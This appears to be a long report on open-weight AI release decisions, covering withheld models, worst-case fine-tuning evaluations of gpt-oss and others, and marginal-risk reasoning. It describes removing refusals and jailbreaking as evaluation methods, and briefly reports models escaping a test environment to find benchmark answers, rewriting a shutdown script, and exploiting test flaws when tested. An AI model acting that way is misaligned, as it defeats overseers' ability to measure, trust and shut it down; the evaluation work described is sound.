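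Meta's red-teaming was slow because it went in rounds. More than 350 people took part across the project. They wrote prompts meant to break the model, the developers trained it against what they found, and the testers tried again. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the number of successful attack prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A version that missed those rounds might be as safe as the others, but Meta would have had no good way of knowing.

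The tests Meta did run on the 34-billion chat model gave mixed results. On an automated test of toxic language, 0.02% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the 70-billion model. On a test of truthfulness, it scored 67.2%, the highest of the four sizes. But when human raters judged responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, its answers broke the safety guidelines more often than those of any of the three sizes Meta released.

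As with gpt-oss, Meta's stated reason for the delay was that it had not tested the model enough, not that the model had failed a test. Meta never said that the last result caused the delay, though many readers would assume it did. Too little red-teaming would itself produce a higher violation rate, so the footnote and the result are consistent without any concealment.

Meta never published the general 34-billion-parameter model, and it didn't announce a cancellation or explain why it kept the model in-house. On 24 August 2023, 37 days after announcing the delay, Meta published Code Llama, a family of programming models that it made by training Llama 2 further on code. One of them had 34 billion parameters, so the public got a model derived from the withheld weights.

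Meta's decision to withhold Llama 2 34B is only a modest precedent for withholding a model near a dangerous threshold. Meta was worried about offensive or harmful answers, and it released a larger and generally more capable model from the same family on the same day. Withholding the 34B model therefore can't have kept much capability from anyone.

### Models that appeared without their weights in 2026

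By 2026 it had become common to offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later. An outsider who sees only the service launch can easily conclude that the developer has stopped the release of the weights.

Moonshot has twice set a deadline for releasing a model's weights and then released them. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), a deadline it met (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it set a deadline of 4 November, and TechNode reported the next day that the weights were out (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

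| Model | First offered or announced | Weights | Explanation for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 17 July | 27 July | Scheduled at launch |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August, to trusted partners | Date unclear | Safety |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | By 17 October | Not out on 17 October | None given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | By 5 November | Scheduled at launch |

GLM-5.3 is the only model in the table with a publicly stated safety reason for holding back its weights. Z.ai launched it on 14 August, the day SiliconANGLE published *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). The company rated the model's hacking and coding skills almost as high as those of the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). ChinaTechNews'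 *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying delayed weights on safety grounds, and took it as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated.

Z.ai described three protections: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would stay with the model after a download. The protections are therefore a better reason to offer GLM-5.3 to partners than to publish it later. A delay could still make publication safer by giving defenders time to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had it.

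The length of the hold is unclear. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's release date as 18 August, which would mean a four-day hold if the date refers to the weights. But it also dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, well before that model's weights came out, so the GLM-5.3 date may not refer to weights either. In November, Z.ai launched another model, GLM-5.4, through its paid coding plan (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). Selling a model by subscription is not evidence that the developer has stopped an open release.

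The French company Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 by 17 October, but Lambert noted that day that its weights were not yet out. Mistral gave no reason. It might have been running safety tests, preparing the files, or hoping to sell access for a few weeks first. Lambert's account of that week suggests that companies may simply rush to announce scores before they are ready to publish the weights. Mistral and the American company Reflection both announced models, and Meta then published a stronger one before either of them had released weights.

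Meta's own release is harder to classify. Before releasing the downloadable Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it additional safety training so that it would resist misuse better without outside guardrails, but Meta has not described this as stopping a release. Some observers thought the training had damaged the model, because it scored below the hosted Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks Meta more likely started from the older version 1.2, in which case the safety training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. Alexandr Wang had said earlier that Meta was preparing version 1.2 for open release. Meta has not explained its silence about the weights of version 1.3.

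Two other stops in 2026 did not involve publishing weights. Meta delayed its Muse agent, a product it runs for users itself. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, over safety concerns, according to Smith (2026) in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, on the conservative news site RedState.

### Who should be able to call a halt, and when

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the release of gpt-oss would be delayed, but the company hasn't disclosed who asked for the delay. Under OpenAI's framework, a worried tester would have had to convince the Safety Advisory Group or Altman to delay the release. Meta also hasn't disclosed who stopped the release of Llama 2 34B.

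It matters a lot whether a release needs someone's approval or only needs nobody to object. DeepSeek's policy requires its ethics committee to approve the weights of its stronger models. Under a rule like that, an unfinished test stops the release automatically, because the committee has nothing to approve. If the release goes ahead unless someone objects, a tester with an ambiguous result has to argue against a date the rest of the company is working towards, before the evidence is complete.

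A reasonable arrangement would let the head of testing pause publication alone for a short period, perhaps two weeks, and require senior approval to resume. A false alarm would then delay publication by two weeks, while the harm from missing a real danger could be permanent. Whoever has the final say should decide on any extension, based on a written account of what the extra time is for, so that the head of testing can't renew the pause indefinitely.

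The cases suggest several triggers for stopping a release. The clearest is an unfinished required test, as with Llama 2 34B. A company shouldn't need an alarming result to stop then. Another trigger is a test result near the threshold. A third is any change to the weights, or to the tools that come with them, after the danger tests. If the June discovery did alter gpt-oss, this third trigger alone would have required new tests.

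News about a closely related model should count too. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had been public since 27 July, so Moonshot could no longer withdraw them, but it could still take the incident into account when deciding whether to publish K3.1 Pro's. A ten-day gap between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights is useful only if someone is testing the model during those days and can cancel the release. Ordinary customers won't do this testing, since they can't fine-tune the weights the way an attacker could after publication.

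### What to announce

Altman did some things well in his notice of 11 July. He published it before the planned release date, admitted that a launch had been imminent, and didn't set a new deadline that might have put pressure on the testers. But the notice was too vague for anyone to check later whether OpenAI had done what it stopped the release to do.

A better notice would say whether the developer is waiting for a test to be completed or reacting to a result. It could name the broad area, such as biology or cyberattack, and say what has to happen before the release can go ahead. It could also give a date for the next update, which puts much less pressure on testers than a new launch date. The developer has good reason to leave out details of the result, which might tell attackers what the model is good at. Naming the area carries little of that risk, particularly when the developer's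 published rules already list the areas it tests.

Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 4 November. A public deadline makes stopping more embarrassing, and some executives will publish a model they have doubts about to avoid the embarrassment. It also makes a halt visible. If Moonshot had missed that date, reporters would have asked why. A developer that sets no date can drop the release without having to explain itself. A conditional promise, with a date and a list of the tests that must finish first, would keep most of the visibility and reduce the pressure to publish.

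### Telling a safety delay from a commercial one

A company can delay a release for both safety and commercial reasons, and even its own executives may not know which was decisive. The most useful evidence is what the developer does with the time. A delay for safety should produce new test results, a safer version of the model, or a decision not to publish. If the delayed model arrives with better general scores and no new safety evidence, the commercial explanation becomes much more likely. OpenAI did publish new safety evidence, but it never released scores for the version it had planned to launch in July, so outsiders can't tell whether it also used the three weeks to make gpt-oss stronger.

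Moonshot provided a comparison of that kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it had not halted anything. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
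| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, as expected from Moonshot's stated aim. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to give up nearly ten points. The reduction was still small compared with the jump from K3, and the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot's figures support the claim that it held back some hacking ability, but they don't show that the released model was safe.

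Developers also differ in what they earn while they delay a release. OpenAI did not sell access to gpt-oss during its delay, so it earned nothing from that model in that time. Z.ai launched a service called OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, while only trusted partners had the model. ChinaTechNews describes the service as a potential gift to companies that want to secure their systems. It also gave Z.ai a product that competitors couldn't copy by downloading the weights. Because withholding the weights helped both safety and sales, the decision is weak evidence of which motive was stronger.

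If a developer has said in advance which result would permit publication, it can't easily keep a safe model closed for commercial reasons and call this caution, or publish a dangerous one because a rival has just launched. To its credit, OpenAI had the High threshold in writing before July 2025, but Altman didn't say that the extra tests were meant to settle whether gpt-oss was below it.

The reason for a single delay will often remain unclear. A series of release decisions would be more informative, especially if it included a case where the company was ahead of its rivals, had a model ready to sell, and still stopped the release.

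## Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models used to report how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that such tests cover only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, they trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, as an attacker might, and then tested the result.

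### The imagined attacker

The attacker in this exercise is technically skilled, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. They can do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. At an assumed price of \$2 per chip-hour, \$1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of what OpenAI used to train the model, and \$5 million buys more than OpenAI used. An attacker who spends close to \$5 million would therefore have enough computing power, and would mainly lack OpenAI's expertise and data.

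Wallace and colleagues used the same *reinforcement learning* system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. Very few attackers would have a system as good, so in this respect the test was harsher than most real attacks would be.

The exercise was narrow in other ways. Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version of the model. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far below the High level there and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They also did not give the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the same training, presumably because it was weaker.

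### Removing the refusals

An attacker's obvious first step is to stop the model from refusing. Wallace and colleagues ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards, the model refused nearly 0% of such requests and did as well as before on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Leaving the refusals in place would have distorted the measurement. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the same model beat the human experts' score, so the 0 had greatly understated its knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also had to get around refusals in the comparison models. For other companies' open models, they used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past refusals, and repeated their requests until the model answered. For OpenAI's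 o3, they used an internal version that does not refuse.

### Biology

OpenAI had already found that web browsing substantially raises a model's scores on biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. They also trained it on specialist biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments. In early trials, the model had lagged furthest behind human experts at finding these mistakes.

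They compared the result with o3, a hosted reasoning model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Their four main tests came out as follows:

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within the noise |
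| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on published lab protocols | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

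*Tacit knowledge* here means what people in a field know but seldom write down. For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory, altered any that came from a publication, and described what would go wrong if someone made a particular error. Because the model could not look up the answers, a low score on this test is more informative than a low score on one that has been online for years.

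The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 comes first on tacit knowledge as well, and the card covers the final release while Wallace and colleagues used the near-final version. The gap between the models and the experts on TroubleshootingBench needs some caution too. OpenAI compared them on 52 questions, one per protocol. For a model that scores 30%, to take a round number, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions could be as large as

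$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{52}}\approx 0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points. That would reach well past the 36.4% mark.

OpenAI also hired SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, to run its own tests. On four automated tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. (For the browsing version, Wallace and colleagues used a Perplexity product that appears to run on R1.) SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Based on all of this, it rated the model below o3 for reliability and depth, a difference that the automated scores didn't show.

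The comparison with other open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for danger or give them the same tools, so they compared the worst case for gpt-oss with roughly the ordinary case for the others. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The fairest comparison uses the released gpt-oss without a browser, and another open model did about as well as that version on most of the tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the released gpt-oss beat the other three models.

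Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Consensus voting, in which several copies of the model answer and the most popular answer wins, added nothing. Even after training specifically on protocols, the model still fell short of the experts on them. The expensive, specialised part of the attack therefore contributed less than the simple parts, and a much poorer attacker than the one OpenAI imagined could probably get most of the gain. Either the model had little more capability to draw out or the specialised training was not very good, and we can't tell which from the scores.

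Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing the biology in the original training data had worked. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After removing refusals from both models, they found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. They suggest that, as a small consolation, an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting such data back.

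### Cyberattack

To train and test the model's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used *capture-the-flag* challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, gave it a terminal and a web browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked every website they could find that contained solutions so that the model couldn't look them up.

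A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

The other test was a set of five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium. No model solved any of the five unaided. OpenAI's two accounts disagree about whether any model succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some did, whereas the model card reports that none did.

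Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two steps that helped most in biology, helped little here. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and it found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its failures to general weaknesses: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches, or guessed at the answer.

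They tried three other ways to raise the score. They trained the model on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, had it choose among several possible next actions, and let it try again many times. The first two added at most four points. For the third, they fitted a curve to the rising success rate,

$$\text{success after } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for repeated mistakes. If each attempt is independent, $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose that $p$ is 10%. With independent attempts, the model needs 14 of them to reach a 75% chance of success, but with $\alpha$ at 0.5 it needs 174. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts. An attacker searching published code for flaws could afford that many, since nobody would see the failures. Someone attacking a live system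 would probably set off alarms long before the 367th try.

### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its account in October 2025.

METR reviewed the method before OpenAI had finished applying it to gpt-oss. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper with results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, transcripts of that model's tests, and a detailed description of the training data. METR and the other reviewers then questioned the OpenAI researchers in a meeting, which lasted an hour according to the model card. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

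OpenAI set limits on what METR could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the elicitation or add a test, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR therefore could not have recommended three more months of work. The 14-day limit is almost three calendar weeks, about as long as the July delay, but neither organisation has said when the review took place.

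METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six:

- OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models on it again.
- It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA.
- It showed how scores change when the model gets more computing time or more attempts.
- It described the attacker's assumed resources more clearly.
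- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so readers could separate unwillingness from inability.

ProtocolQA received this much attention because it was the only one of the four biology tests METR considered on which o3 had not yet beaten the human experts. METR regarded o3 as close to the High level, so a flaw in that test could have decided how OpenAI classified a model. OpenAI also received a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but kept the test because it gave a safety signal that the others did not. Keeping it was not necessarily the cautious choice. If a model has to beat the experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, dropping the test would have made the High level easier to reach, and OpenAI would have had to apply its strictest safeguards sooner.

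The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI did this only in part. It replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test scores, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the registration procedure. The model card does give the 80th-percentile expert score as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but outsiders still can't tell how many such thresholds a model would have to pass.

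OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11. It counted nine of METR's as adopted, while METR's table has eight, probably because METR did not count the recommendation about criteria. The strongest suggestion that OpenAI declined was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this in some of the cyber work and expected little from extending it. Its results made that plausible, but attackers can retry as often as they like, and rerunning the tests would have taken few resources compared with the training.

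METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and it did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared what the published paper and an earlier draft said about the thresholds, the point on which METR had the most doubt.

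The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes its own weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the retraining. This would be a fairly ordinary course of events, since OpenAI published gpt-oss for people to build on.

### Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro

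Thinking Machines Lab published its Inkling model in July 2026, and Inkling-Small two weeks later. It describes three kinds of test: its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations with early access, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do. The internal evaluations covered weapons, hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Among the outside organisations, Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tried to get the models to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

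Thinking Machines Lab's testing of Inkling was broader than OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss and included loss of control, which OpenAI's did not, but the published evidence is much thinner. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what Inkling could do without safeguards, which corresponds to OpenAI's first step. The card does not describe a second step of training the model to be better at something dangerous, and it gives no capability scores for biology, chemistry or hacking. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling would not add materially to the risk from existing open models, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

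Testing Inkling-Small separately was a good decision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the full Inkling, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 77.6%. Inkling-Small also runs on far less hardware. A developer that tests only its largest model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, could miss a smaller model that is just as useful to an attacker.

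ChinaTechNews calls testing without service safeguards the centrepiece of DeepSeek's new policy. A week before the policy came out, an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), tested the model with and without its guardrails and compared it with its previous version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open models in all five areas Concordia tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human experts on some tests and might make laboratory problems easier to solve. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to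 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

These were *black-box* tests, in which the testers sent requests through an API and read the replies. They could not fine-tune the weights as an attacker could, so a determined person could probably cause a larger drop than the jailbreaks did. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) gives 13 August as the release date, more than three months before Concordia published its assessment. The results therefore came too late to inform DeepSeek's decision to release this model, though they could inform decisions about the next one.

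| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | V4 Pro 0813 (Concordia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, adapted to the model |
| Training to remove refusals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training to add dangerous ability | Yes | None in the model card | No |
| Outside testers | SecureBio | Four organisations | Concordia |
| Before the weights came out | Yes | Yes | No |

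OpenAI's test remains the most demanding of the three because only its published account includes training to add ability. DeepSeek's new rule would still be less demanding, because its published terms leave the model's refusals in place, so a developer could pass with a model that declines every dangerous question.

Other researchers have extended the method to specialised biology models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning on public data as a normal part of an attack, along with looking inside the model for knowledge that it does not show in its answers. Testing refusals would be of little use for these models, since the worry is about the designs they produce rather than what they agree to discuss.

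### How the results can mislead

A worst-case test shows only what one team got out of a model with the methods it tried, so weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI says in its model card that its cyber scores are probably lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised the scores, including better software around the model to keep track of a long task, specialist hacking tools, and more varied training data, since they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not repeat the first stage of training with the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

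The cyber results are especially prone to this error because the model so often failed by managing its time poorly and using tools clumsily. Other people are constantly improving how models do both, and an attacker would benefit from their work. OpenAI's test may also overstate what attackers could do, if the realistic ones are small groups without its training system. Giving an independent team the same weights and budget would show whether it can beat the developer's score.

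Benchmarks also mislead when they are too easy. On StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to known jailbreaks, all nine models in the Inkling card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, with Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 98.6%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a harder test, Inkling scored 78.0% and V4 Pro 36.0%. A *saturated* benchmark, on which nearly every model scores close to the maximum, hides such differences. It therefore understates any difference in danger between a developer's candidate and existing models. When the developer is comparing the model with human experts instead, an easy test tends to exaggerate the danger, because the model can pass it without being able to do the harder parts of the work.

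A test can also be too hard to be informative. OpenAI ran each cyber range 30 times and saw no unaided success. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to

$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%$$

at 95% confidence. An attacker with that chance would succeed about once in every 11 attempts. A score of zero can therefore make a model look further from success than it is, and the next version may seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

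The tests also only approximate the real danger, which nobody can safely measure. Most biology tests ask for written answers, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, so high scores probably overstate the danger. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores leave out other things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy the model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up. Hacking tests can overstate the danger because puzzle designers make sure that a solution exists, while a real network may not have a weakness the model can exploit. They can also understate it, because a tester assigns the model a particular target, while a criminal can scan thousands of organisations and attack the weakest.

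A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Concordia found frequent signs of this in its shutdown tests, the source of the widely reported 40% figure. It is unclear which way this skews the results, because the model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat an artificial scenario as a game and do something it would not do in ordinary use. Concordia also found that the model tended to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Answers obtained this way inflate a capability score, though the tendency to look for shortcuts is itself a reason for concern.

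Developers can choose flattering tests without intending to, and fixing the list of tests in advance guards against this. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, chose its benchmarks before it saw how DeepSeek V4 would do on them. The model was competitive with leading American models on many of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but did worse on several that the report had left out, including one on hacking. DeepSeek's selection made the model look more capable, which helps when promoting it. In a danger assessment, a developer free to choose the tests would be tempted to pick ones on which the model looks weak.

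A shortage of time mostly makes a model look safer, because testers stop before they have tried everything. It can also distort comparisons with rival models. SecureBio finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so gpt-oss looked like a bigger advance over other open models than it did a few weeks later, when OpenAI added those two to the comparison. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) gives evidence that open models can also gain harmful abilities after release, when testing is over.

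A single score doesn't show how much effort went into it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an open problem how to estimate the loss of safeguards as a function of an attacker's time, data and effort. Developers could already publish a rough version by plotting danger scores against the amount of malicious fine-tuning, as Wallace and colleagues did for the long biology questions. If the curve is still rising when the testers run out of time, the final score is too low. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that more of the same training would not help an attacker, who may try something else.

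## Judging whether the result is too close to the limit

After testing, a developer can ask whether the candidate is below a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, and whether publishing the weights would add much to what people can already download. The first question concerns what Wallace and colleagues call *absolute* risk, and the second concerns *marginal* risk. The answers can differ, since a model above the limit may add almost nothing if several equally dangerous ones are already public. A model well below the limit may still be far better than any other open model.

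OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk for gpt-oss-120b. On absolute risk, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned version had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack. On marginal risk, OpenAI decided that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because at least one other open model scored about as well on most of the tests. It made no such comparison for cyberattack, where its only baseline was its own hosted model o3.

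OpenAI's finding on marginal risk depended on when it finished its assessment, because it relied on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, that came out partway through. If OpenAI had finished in June, the same weights would have looked like a modest advance in the biological capabilities of open models.

Thinking Machines Lab relied mainly on marginal risk for Inkling, reasoning that neither of its two models was among the most capable available. But it called a finding of no advance over existing models "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing harmful abilities easier to use, since the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise.

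DeepSeek's lowest tier, L1, depends only on the comparison, and a candidate in that tier needs no red-line analysis. If another company had already published a model over DeepSeek's red line, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker model L1 without having to check whether the weaker model was over the line too.

### The case for marginal risk

The standard academic argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They propose that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of the risk open models add, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainty. When they applied this framework to earlier research on misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open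 models added.

The approach rules out a common kind of weak evidence, such as a model explaining how to culture a bacterium when a student could find the same explanation in a textbook. It also focuses on the only thing the developer controls, which is the difference that releasing the weights would make. Withholding a model can't prevent harm that people would do just as easily with another one.

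Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test corresponds to a real ability to make a weapon. But a test that is too easy is too easy for every model, so much of the error cancels out when a developer compares two of them. The developer can therefore conclude more safely that its model is about as good as Kimi K2 than that it is below the level at which novices could succeed.

Models with similar scores can differ in risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores, not how easy each model is to run and fine-tune. Kimi K2 has nearly a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory would take about 13 chips with 80 GB each, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. An attacker with a small budget could therefore do things with gpt-oss-120b that they couldn't do with Kimi K2, even if both models contained the same knowledge of biology.

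### The rising baseline

Marginal risk has a more serious weakness when many developers publish in turn. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a danger test, the limit is 60, and everyone agrees that a 5-point increase is small.

| | Score | Added to the best open model | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model at the start | 40 | | 20 |
| Release 1 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Release 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
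| Release 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Release 4 | 60 | 5 | 0 |

Each of the four developers can truthfully report that its model adds little, and after the fourth release anyone can download a model at the limit. Wallace and colleagues warned that their own method has this problem, because a series of releases could take open models to High or Critical without any single large step. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

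The steps can also be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks as K3 had a few months earlier, but it did not surpass the best open model, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that the fault is in the arithmetic. Let $H(s)$ be the harm to expect when the best open model scores $s$. The harm added by the four releases comes to

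$$[H(45)-H(40)]+[H(50)-H(45)]+[H(55)-H(50)]+[H(60)-H(55)]=H(60)-H(40).$$

If each developer accurately measured how much harm its own model added, those amounts would sum to the total harm. The mistake is to treat a small addition as zero. Equal increases in score may also add very different amounts of harm. Going from 40 to 45 might help nobody, while going from 55 to 60 might let an amateur complete the task. In principle, developers should therefore judge each addition by its harm, but they can measure scores and not harm, so in practice they will go on using scores.

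Another reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little. If the fourth developer holds its model back, the best open model stays at 55 only until somebody else publishes one at 60. That is true, but the extra time may be useful, and every developer in the series can make the same argument, so none would stop if they all accepted it. A more persuasive reply is that gradual releases let people adapt. Software companies can fix the flaws that a 50-point model finds before a 55-point model arrives, provided the releases are far enough apart. Defenses against biological threats take much longer to improve.

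The simplest remedy is a fixed ceiling that applies regardless of what others have published. In the example, a ceiling of 60 stops only the fourth release. With the 14-point safety margin used earlier for published weights (6 for error and 8 for later gains), the first release just passes and the ceiling stops the second, because 50 plus 14 is more than 60.

Another remedy is to compare every model with the tools of a fixed year, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, discusses in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). At the time, OpenAI used 2021 and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon compared its models with whatever research and tools were publicly available. A fixed year prevents what the forum calls a "shifting goalpost", where each new model seems to add little to existing tools while its absolute ability becomes dangerous. The forum also says a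 fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run. By 2030, almost any model might give a novice meaningful help compared with 2021, and the comparison would no longer identify the models worth withholding.

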